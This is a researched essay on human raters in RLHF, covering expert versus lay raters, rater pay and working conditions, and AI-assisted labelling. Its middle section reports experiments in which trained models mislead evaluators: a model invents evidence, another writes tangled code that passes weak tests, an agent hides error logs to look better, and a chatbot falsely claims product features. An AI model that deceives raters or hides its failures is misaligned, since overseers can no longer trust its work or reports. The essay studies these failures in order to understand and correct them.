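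A clean test would ask experts and lay raters to judge the same pairs, train one model on each set of ratings, and compare the two models. The best-known public dataset from specialists doesn't quite do this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 raters through two data companies, Scale AI and Translated. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions, work experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency for questions in other languages. Three to five raters judged each pair, and each wrote a short reason for their choice. They could search the web but not use language models.

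Reward models trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the previous best reported results. The specialists may have contributed little to this gain, but the comparison can't isolate their effect. Nearly half the pairs came from the general pool of raters, and the dataset was more than four times the size of its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference, with longer conversations and a wider range of tasks.

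Agreement among the raters doesn't help either. After cleaning, κ was 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general questions, so specialists agreed with each other about as much as generalists did. But the cleaning makes high agreement hard to avoid. Raters chose from −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, where the sign shows which answer they preferred. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to one another and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Among five ratings, at least three must have the same sign, and ratings with the same sign are never more than two points apart, so even five ratings chosen at random would always pass this filter.

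Wang and colleagues also make an indirect argument for specialists, pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring them in 2025 despite having the strongest language models available to do the labelling. This is reasonable evidence that the companies find specialists useful, but not that specialists are useful for preference comparisons in particular, because companies also pay them to write questions, example answers and marking criteria.

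### Matching raters to questions

Even an expert is a layperson on most subjects. In *The Expertise Problem* (2022), Daniels-Koch and Freedman pointed out that how reliable a judgement is depends on both the person and the part of the task being judged. The RLHF algorithms of the time treated all judgements as if they came from one source. Daniels-Koch and Freedman built a test environment with teachers of varying expertise and explored ways to choose which one to ask for feedback.

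A worked example shows what is at stake. Suppose a lawyer judges 95% of legal comparisons correctly but only 55% of medical ones, and a pharmacist does the reverse. The developer could handle their ratings in three ways:

| Method | Data needed, compared with error-free ratings |
|---|---|
| Assign questions at random and treat all ratings alike | 4.0 times |
| Assign questions at random, but give ratings outside the rater's field less weight | 2.4 times |
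| Send each question to the rater who knows the field | 1.2 times |

These figures apply to close preferences and random errors. If fluent mistakes fool the pharmacist on most legal questions, those errors aren't random, and more data won't make up for them.

In December 2024 the rules changed for contractors who rated Google's Gemini at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a report by TechCrunch, which had seen the internal guidance. Earlier guidelines had told contractors to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new version read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could skip a prompt only if much of it was missing or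 if it contained harmful content that required special consent.

One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified. The old rule allowed the third method in the table, while the new one allowed the second at best, and only if the notes stayed attached to the ratings and somebody used them.

Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help measure how well its systems work. If so, the main risk was that mistaken ratings would distort Google's measurements rather than its training data. That could still do harm if Google used the measurements to decide which version of a model to release.

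Some of Google's contractors had advanced training, including an assistant professor of anthropology described in The Christian Science Monitor. A doctorate in anthropology helps a rater judge an answer about kinship but is of little use for one about drug doses.

### The market for specialists

By 2026, supplying paid specialists to AI developers had become a large business. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as companies that supply programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

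The highest rates are a poor guide to ordinary pay. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the typical advertised rate was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. AITraining.jobs is a job board with an interest in attracting applicants, and advertised rates don't show how many hours of work anyone gets.

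The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each a day, or three hours' work at $45 an hour. Companies such as Mercor sell expert data and so have a reason to stress their contractors' qualifications. Their claims about quality therefore need outside evidence.

Raters often do more than choose between answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a writer called Katya (a pseudonym) through two Mercor projects. In the first, hundreds of people invented questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. One task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

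A specialist can write a list of criteria for judging answers, called a rubric. An LLM judge can then apply the specialist's knowledge to thousands of later answers. But the specialist must foresee how answers could go wrong. If a lawyer's rubric for a tenancy question never mentions the notice period, an answer with the wrong period can still earn full marks.

Katya's screening consisted of a video interview with an AI system that asked specific questions about her CV, followed by a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Her second project was to assess real conversations between a chatbot and users who seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. The briefing began 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Her experience in journalism and marketing may have helped her judge tone, but there is no sign in the account that Mercor checked whether she knew how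 to teach English.

This is one person's story, and other projects may match people to tasks more carefully, but it shows that a company can recruit a skilled professional and then give her work outside her expertise.

### Where human judgement still adds most

In 2024 human experts were clearly better than language models at labelling specialist texts. *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (2024) compared labels from four leading models with labels from experts. On average the models fell 32 to 43 points short, and the best single result was still about 20 points behind. The study treated the experts' labels as correct, so no model could have outscored them.

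Much has changed since then on tasks with checkable answers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. A programmer who rates such a model's code may know less about the problem than the model does. A good set of automatic tests will often catch more mistakes than the programmer would, and at lower cost.

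Developers therefore gain most from human judgement where no program can check the answer, as with legal strategy, teaching, difficult personal advice or the quality of prose. But experts disagree on these tasks, and results may take months to appear. Hiring specialists doesn't remove those difficulties, so developers have also tried to make each human judgement more accurate or to need fewer judgements.

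### Giving raters AI help

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code for raters to read. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

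CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. A critique lets the rater inspect one suspicious line instead of searching the whole program, but he still has to know enough to tell whether the critique is right. If he doesn't, his rating may just repeat CriticGPT's opinion.

Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Skywork AI later measured how much giving raters different kinds of help improved a reward model. The same raters checked three similar sets of comparisons, with more help on each successive set. The researchers added each set to the same starting data and averaged the resulting reward model's scores over several benchmarks.

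| What the raters had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new ratings (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before this test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 from unaided raters could be due to chance. The full procedure clearly helped. Raters had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run code, but they made the final decision themselves.

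In the same year, NVIDIA had banned its raters from using language models. A ban keeps human ratings independent of AI judgements, which matters if a developer wants people to catch an AI system's mistakes. Skywork's results suggest that a ban can also make the ratings worse. They don't show how much the search engine, the AI assistants and the stricter procedure each contributed to the gain, because the raters received all three together.

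### Sending only the hard cases to people

Another approach is to let a language model label everything and ask people only about the cases it is likely to get wrong. In *RLTHF*, a project led by Microsoft researchers, GPT-4o labels all the pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from its labels. The software sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label, keeps the labels with strong agreement, and reverses those with the strongest disagreement. People label a batch of the remaining doubtful pairs. Their labels count several times over in the next round of training, and the process repeats.

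The method raised accuracy at predicting human preferences from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of chatbot comparisons, with human labels on 6% of the data. It raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0% on a set of Reddit summaries, with human labels on 7%. Each human label on HH-RLHF improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair. Repeating the process without human labels gave almost no improvement.

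The researchers then used the labels to train language models and counted how often an LLM judge preferred the trained models' answers to the starting model's. On HH-RLHF, the win rate was 49.2% with AI labels alone, 55.7% with human labels alone and 58.1% with the mixture.

However, no new people took part. When the method needed a human label, the software looked it up in the cleaned version of the public dataset mentioned in the previous section, in which the researchers had reversed the labels that conflicted with a reward model. This made the simulated rater unusually consistent. A real rater would probably make most of their mistakes on the doubtful pairs this method sends them, and each mistake would count several times, as each label does. In Wu's experiment, errors on close pairs did the most damage.

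The method can also miss mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always prefers an outdated medical guideline, for instance, the reward model will learn that preference and agree strongly with the labels, so the software will treat those pairs as easy and keep them. *RLTHF* has people check a sample of the easy pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. This check would reveal a general misunderstanding of the task but could easily miss an error confined to one subject.

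### Using human labels to guide AI labels

Skywork combined human and AI labelling on a much larger scale. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million public preference pairs and could not have paid people to read most of them. Raters carefully checked a small set using the full procedure above. Language models labelled other pairs, each presented alongside similar pairs that people had already judged. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones.

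The software then looked for more pairs like those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. It fetched up to eight similar pairs for each one the model got wrong. When the model was right, the software fetched fewer pairs the more confident the model was, such as three at 70% confidence. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the process continued on the remaining data without people and kept 26 million pairs.

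The best reward model trained on those 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. Style also affected the new model's choices much less. When the wrong answer in an RM-Bench pair had the richer presentation, the new model picked the correct answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the earlier model.

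Adding 12 million uncleaned pairs brought no improvement, while a reward model trained on about 290,000 cleaned pairs beat the previous best. In a separate test of the first round, filtering by people raised the score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. Showing the language models similar human judgements improved their labelling by 0.9 points.

Liu and colleagues conclude that human checking is crucial, but their results fit a narrower conclusion, that people with good tools beat either people or language models working alone. The checkers had search engines and AI assistants, and the unaided raters in their other experiment gained only 0.4 points. Cost also ruled out using the latest reasoning models for the labelling, so the language models used were not the strongest of 2025, and better ones might need less human guidance today.

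The method also makes unusual judgements less likely to be kept. Raters followed AI-written guidelines for each pair, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may suppress minority preferences. In the automatic stage, the software discarded pairs whose labels disagreed with a reward model trained on the human-checked data. Suppose a specialist had correctly preferred a plain answer because the polished one got a rare drug interaction wrong. If neither the raters nor the language models knew about the interaction, the software would probably have discarded her judgement as a mistake.

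## Can training on ratings teach a model to persuade instead of being right?

Training on ratings can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate, because a rater who can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a correct one rewards both. The theory behind this is solid, but the experimental evidence is weaker than it first looked because critics found serious flaws in the best-known study. No one has yet reliably measured how often ordinary training on paid ratings has this effect.

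### Why persuasion earns reward

Suppose raters can't distinguish correct answers to a hard question from convincing wrong ones. The reward model learns to give both a score of 2, and to give 0 to anything unconvincing, such as a muddled argument or an admission that the model doesn't know. With β = 1, ideal training under the standard objective multiplies the odds of a convincing answer over an unconvincing one by e², or about 7.4:

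| Answer | Reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 2 | 10% | 21% |
| Wrong but convincing | 2 | 30% | 62% |
| Unconvincing | 0 | 60% | 17% |

Convincing correct answers and convincing wrong ones both become twice as common. The wrong ones still outnumber the correct ones three to one, because they were easier for the model to produce before training and the reward increased both by the same factor.

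Real raters catch some mistakes. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then:

approval rate = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Suppose 50% of a model's answers are correct (c), and raters approve 80% of the correct answers (t) and 40% of the wrong ones (f). Raters then approve 60% of all answers. Raising c by ten points adds four points of approval, while raising f by ten points adds five, so in this case the model gains slightly more approval by making wrong answers more persuasive than by making more answers correct. The gain from accuracy shrinks as wrong answers become more convincing. If f were already 70%, raising c by ten points would add only one point of approval.

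A model can learn to persuade without any plan to deceive, because training makes any kind of answer that scores well more likely. Much depends on how hard it is for the model to find the correct answer. When that is easy, accuracy may still be the simpler way to raise its score.

### An experiment with timed evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, QuALITY, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the programming task, APPS, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average).

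The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, the researchers trained two versions, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other from the general preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for APPS. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This score correlated with evaluators' verdicts (r = 0.59) almost as well as the verdicts of different evaluators correlated with each other (0.63), but training on this task used no human ratings.

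People then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training. On the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could see the text. On the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per answer and could run the code.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
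|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted as right | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after figures are for the same questions. In the first column, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

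Carelessness probably doesn't explain the rise in errors. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts and had dismissed applicants who simply agreed with the model. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. Error rates rose for 71% of readers in one reading condition, 76% in the other, and nine of the ten programmers.

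But the time limit made the reading task very hard. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most adults about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Their error rate was above 40% before the training began.

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained version's arguments also contradicted themselves less often.

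The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed simple tests. One of its faulty programs passed all three tests an evaluator wrote but failed about two thirds of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed more of the full set, but evaluators could spot its missing step because the code was clearly laid out.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers. Accuracy rose, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted grew much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, led the models to mislead.

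The researchers then tried to detect the faulty programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than chance, although a similar one had been almost perfect at catching bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

### What critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026) that much of the effect may come from bugs. They had planned to build on the experiment, but became suspicious when their reruns produced models that gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

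They found two problems in the code for the reading task. The first was that the reward models were given the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. Their scores could therefore reflect whether the argument sounded right, but not whether it was true. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs but doesn't comment on the missing story.

The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of each story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o rated 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set as insufficient. These ratings could be wrong, but GPT-4o answered 92–95% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

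In most cases, then, the model could not work out the right answer. It could only guess and make the guess sound good, and the reward could not penalise an invented quotation. In the approval formula, c stayed near 50%, so training could raise the score only by making the arguments more appealing.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern for the general reward model, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and changed the prompts. The reward hacking disappeared, and accuracy reached about 72% after training, compared with about 50% in the original experiment.

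This is strong evidence that the missing story text lowered accuracy, but weaker evidence about what caused the hacking. When the critics shortened the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the hacking did not return. So the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it. One prompt change had the model reason before answering. Another told the reward model to distrust any quotation that didn't match the story word for word, which makes fabricated evidence much less likely to earn a high reward.

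This result also depends on how Chandna and colleagues defined hacking, which they counted only when the reward rose and accuracy fell. Their definition excludes a model whose arguments become more convincing while its accuracy stays flat, although Wen and colleagues had reported something close to this.

The critics reran one of the three settings. They did not repeat the human study, so they don't know whether people would have found their retrained model's mistakes more convincing. They had a small academic computing budget, and each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days.

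For the programming task, they checked the code but did not retrain the model. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on this task.

### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied in a statement published with the criticism. They wrote that they had intended the reward models to be flawed because the experiment was meant to imitate flawed supervision. Real raters with little time can't check a long article either. They still call the result unintended because they never rewarded deception directly or trained the model on examples of it, but they accept that people may draw the line between intended and unintended differently.

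The critics have a good point about the reward model. Raters do judge summaries of reports they haven't read and advice about contracts they haven't seen, and a reward model trained on such judgements may be just as uninformed. But the evaluators in the human study had the whole text and still accepted more wrong answers after the model's training. The criticism is about how the model became misleading, so it doesn't change that finding.

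The reply is less convincing about the shortened stories. It says that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. That may be so, but if the model can't see the relevant passage, that is a different problem from raters being unable to check it. A developer who noticed that the passage was missing would fix that, and the critics' rerun suggests that accuracy would greatly improve.

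The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to mislead people when neither it nor its reward model has the facts. It gives little evidence about how strong the effect is when the model could have been right.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

A rater may also lack facts because they can't see much of the model's work. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may run hundreds of commands and show the rater only a log or a final summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. It assumes the rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever outcome seems better on average given that belief.

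In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Installing the driver earns 1 point. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also run the CUDA installation in a way that hides any error message, but a hidden failure carries a further penalty, set here at 5 points.

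If the agent hides a failure, the log shows only that the driver was installed, exactly as it would if the agent had stopped there. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that such a log conceals a failure. The log then looks worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1 point, while a failure that the agent reports honestly scores 1 − 5 = −4. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the averages are:

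| What the agent does | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −1 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 1 | 5 |

RLHF would teach the agent to hide its errors, and more ratings from the same rater would only reinforce this behavior. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation because the agent gets higher ratings by making its work look better than it is.

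A more suspicious rater would remove the incentive to hide errors. Once the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 50%, an honest error report looks better than silence. But suspicion can create another problem. If CUDA succeeds only 30% of the time, trying to install it is worth 0.5 on average, and the agent should stop at the driver. A rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 60% would score that choice at −5, so training would push the agent to take a poor gamble on CUDA just to show that it wasn't hiding a failure. The paper's name for this is overjustification.

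Lang and colleagues prove that training can go wrong in only two ways in their setting. If training produces behaviour that looks better to the rater than the best behaviour but is actually worse, the gap between apparent and true value must have grown. This can happen only if the rater overestimates the agent more or underestimates it less. The second is harmful when the agent gives up real value to achieve it. The result also covers DPO.

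The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that the rater weighs probabilities consistently, which people often don't. It also assumes that the rater doesn't know how the agent behaves. A perfectly rational rater who knew that this agent always hid its errors would read a log without errors as a failure and mark it down. The danger is therefore greatest when training changes a model's behavior faster than raters learn about it.

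One possible remedy is to give the training algorithm information about what the rater can see and believes. In four small simulations based on two such examples, this led to the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attribute one of those results to luck. In real work, nobody knows a rater's beliefs that precisely. Mixing in some expensive ratings from people who inspect everything is probably more practical, and Lang and colleagues suggest that too.

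### Asking for ratings after the outcome

Another remedy is to collect the rating after the rater knows how things turned out. A shopper can say right away whether a sales assistant was pleasant, but learns only later whether the television does what the assistant promised. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *RLHS*, using a language model to simulate the outcome so that no one has to make a bad purchase to produce the data.

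The researchers built a simulated shop with three options per product. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. A customer scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, with more points for a lower price. Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and supplied the preference comparisons, either straight after the chat or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

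With immediate feedback, one small model reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true score fell to −0.71. It had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With feedback after the outcome, satisfaction was 0.41, but the true score was +0.18.

Unlike the model in the QuALITY experiment, this chatbot was given the facts, and training still taught it to make false claims. A rater's ignorance can therefore be enough to teach a model to make false claims, at least when the rater is a simulated customer who cannot check them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a marketplace test. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and true but misleading statements all became more common.

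Liang and colleagues also tried their chatbots on 200 people recruited online, each of whom used one of the two versions:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

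A company that compared these two chatbots by their immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between them.

The simulated outcome works because the simulator is given the product's real features, so a smooth sales pitch can't change the result. The simulator doesn't need to be very powerful. When the small chatbot's own underlying model ran the simulation, the true score was still positive, at 0.12.

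The method can miss whatever the simulated outcome leaves out. In one case, a chatbot told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, although a $770 one had them too. The customer learned that the dishwasher they bought did have adjustable racks, so they had no reason to complain. Shopping for a listed feature is an unusually easy case, because the outcome is clear and immediate. A simulator would have much more trouble predicting whether a career change will work out.

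The training ratings came from an AI system, which might react differently from people. To check, the researchers asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the AI's preference in all ten. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true agreement rate of about 70%.

### What has been shown for paid raters

The mechanism itself is hardly in dispute. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in released products trained on users' reactions. But they think we can learn little from the original experiment about whether, or how much, this happens in ordinary training on paid ratings. The experiments don't settle this, because each lacks something that a convincing test would need:

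| Experiment | Source of the training reward | Did the model have the information it needed? | Did people judge the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Human ratings | Rarely | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Two simple automatic tests | In about two thirds of cases | Yes |
| Chandna and colleagues, rerun | Human ratings | Yes | No |
| Liang and colleagues, shopping | Simulated customers | Yes | Yes |

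A better test would train a capable model on new comparisons from paid raters, with the relevant sources available to everyone, and then measure how often other people accept its mistakes. Until someone runs this test, the large increases in the QuALITY experiment are best read as examples of what can happen under bad conditions, not as estimates of the effect of commercial training.

Developers can look for the effect in their own models without waiting for that study. They could have specialists with ample time check whether a few hundred answers from before and after training are correct, then measure what share of the wrong answers ordinary raters approved. If that share rises after training while accuracy stays flat, the higher ratings are coming from persuasion.

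## Do raters pay attention, and how can anyone tell?

Some raters read both answers closely, while others skim, guess or ask a chatbot. There are no good public figures on how many do each. Companies use several checks, which catch random guessing fairly well but are much less reliable at catching raters who copy a chatbot's choices. Some of these checks also penalise careful raters who disagree with the majority.

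### Why raters rush

The most detailed recent account of the job is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the non-profit TechEquity. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 people in the United States who do data work for AI companies, and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks.

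The percentages may not hold for raters in general, because people with a grievance were probably more likely to respond and the sample includes content moderators and search raters as well as people who judge chatbot answers. The descriptions of how the work is organised are more useful, because they show why someone might stop reading carefully.

Time limits are the clearest example of working conditions that discourage careful rating. Employers often set an "average estimated time" for each task. Of the 69% of respondents who had to meet these times, more than half felt the times were often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at the data company Telus said that the system paid only for the estimated time, so a person who was given five minutes to check a three-hour video and took ten was paid for only five.

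At $15 an hour, the median wage in the survey, a task whose paid time is limited to five minutes pays $1.25. A rater who spends ten minutes on it earns $7.50 an hour, so the limit makes an hourly wage work like pay per task. A former worker at Outlier, a rating platform owned by Scale AI, described a harsher rule on some projects, where a task expired after an hour and the worker was paid nothing for it.

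More than 60% of respondents sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time. Skipping is better than guessing, but it probably removes the longest and hardest answers from the data.

Fatigue is another likely cause of careless ratings. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, mostly without pay, and more than half had another job. Krista Pawloski works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. She described leaving the computer on and starting work at 3 a.m. when well-paid tasks appeared. The survey didn't measure whether tired people rated less accurately, but they probably did.

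Only 14% of raters surveyed said that the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. Nearly a third had been suspended, usually without pay, and one worker reported that a manager had warned, "you better get your times down or you won't have a job".

A rater who knows that reviewers measure speed, but not how they judge quality, has a good reason to hurry. She also has a reason to pick the answer a reviewer would approve of, even if she thinks the other one is better. If many raters guess at the same reviewer's taste, they will make the same errors, and their agreement will look like a sign of quality.

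Challenging a reviewer may not be worth the trouble. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked their answer down. Managers often preferred not to deal with appeals and told workers to raise their average by doing more tasks.

Some of Google's raters have complained publicly about their treatment. Fortune (2025) reports a complaint alleging that the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic illegally silenced workers over pay. In April 2025, GlobalLogic employees also published a letter asking for fairer pay and job security (The Nation, 2025). People who are afraid to discuss pay may also be reluctant to tell a manager that the rating instructions make no sense.

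Raters already faced these pressures when Google's chatbot was called Bard. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relayed a Bloomberg report about contractors who reviewed the chatbot's answers at great speed for as little as $14 an hour.

Other raters describe careful work. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) includes interviews with several who worked for Outlier. Eliza Partika, who earned $17–20 an hour on most projects, rated chatbot answers in half-hour blocks and looked up scientific and mathematical claims. Others checked names and figures much as they would for a news story. These are the journalists' own accounts, but they suggest that conditions vary considerably even within one platform.

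### Guessing, sabotage and chatbots

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation published by the news site 404 Media on 22 September 2026, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who work on OpenAI's models. Their work includes rating ChatGPT's answers to real users. The rules forbid them to use AI for the work, and two of the three said people had lost their jobs for doing so.

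One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter. They said they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told 404 Media that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

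That's probably right if such raters are rare. A random choice adds no information, while a deliberately wrong one cancels out a careful rating. The formula for random errors given earlier implies that a developer needs about 11% more data if 5% of ratings are random, and about 23% more if 5% are deliberately wrong.

Accounts from four anonymous contractors and some internal documents show that these things happen, but not how often. One contractor said that companies had caught "tons" of people using AI in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% of them or 20%.

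Skywork got its best ratings from people who were allowed to use AI assistants, so AI help doesn't have to make ratings worse. But when a rater passes off a chatbot's choice as their own, the developer pays human rates for an AI label and mistakes it for an independent human judgement.

If many raters use the same chatbot, they share its mistakes. Suppose 60% of careful raters would choose the correct answer from a difficult pair, but the chatbot picks the wrong one. If a fifth of the raters copy the chatbot, the correct answer gets only 48% of the votes. The reward model then learns to score the wrong answer higher, even though most of the raters who judged for themselves chose the correct one.

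### How common is AI use?

Researchers have measured AI use mainly in surveys and writing tasks, where people type their answers. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of MTurk workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text. Xu and Malkin (2026) cite that estimate in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. In July and August 2025, they paid 250 Americans to complete a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded their keystrokes, their pasting and how often they switched browser tabs.

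In one study, fewer than 10% of people on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants, seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer, compared with more than 80% on MTurk. Everyone in the study had an approval rating above 98% on their platform, so requiring a high rating did little to screen out people who used AI.

Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm that any particular answer came from AI, and their definition of AI use includes people who only had it correct their grammar. When they asked 50 other Prolific users not to use AI, none appeared to. But the original group of 50 included at most four AI users, so the difference could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk lowered data quality, perhaps because people who could no longer paste an answer typed a careless one.

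For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about crowd workers' use of AI. Of 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. These figures count researchers who noticed AI use, so they don't show what share of workers use it. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it.

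No one seems to have published how often people who do preference comparisons use AI. A comparison takes one click, so a rater who wants to save effort can guess. AI saves more time when a rater must also explain the choice or write an ideal answer, as many projects now require. The survey figures are therefore probably a better guide to those tasks than to comparisons alone.

### Catching AI use

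The documents Cox obtained tell reviewers of contractors' work not to use AI detectors because "they are not reliable". The reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work, and are told to judge the overall pattern. Velutharambath and colleagues found that researchers rely on similar clues. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 28 mentioned an AI-like writing style and 28 unusually fast work, but only five had used a detector.

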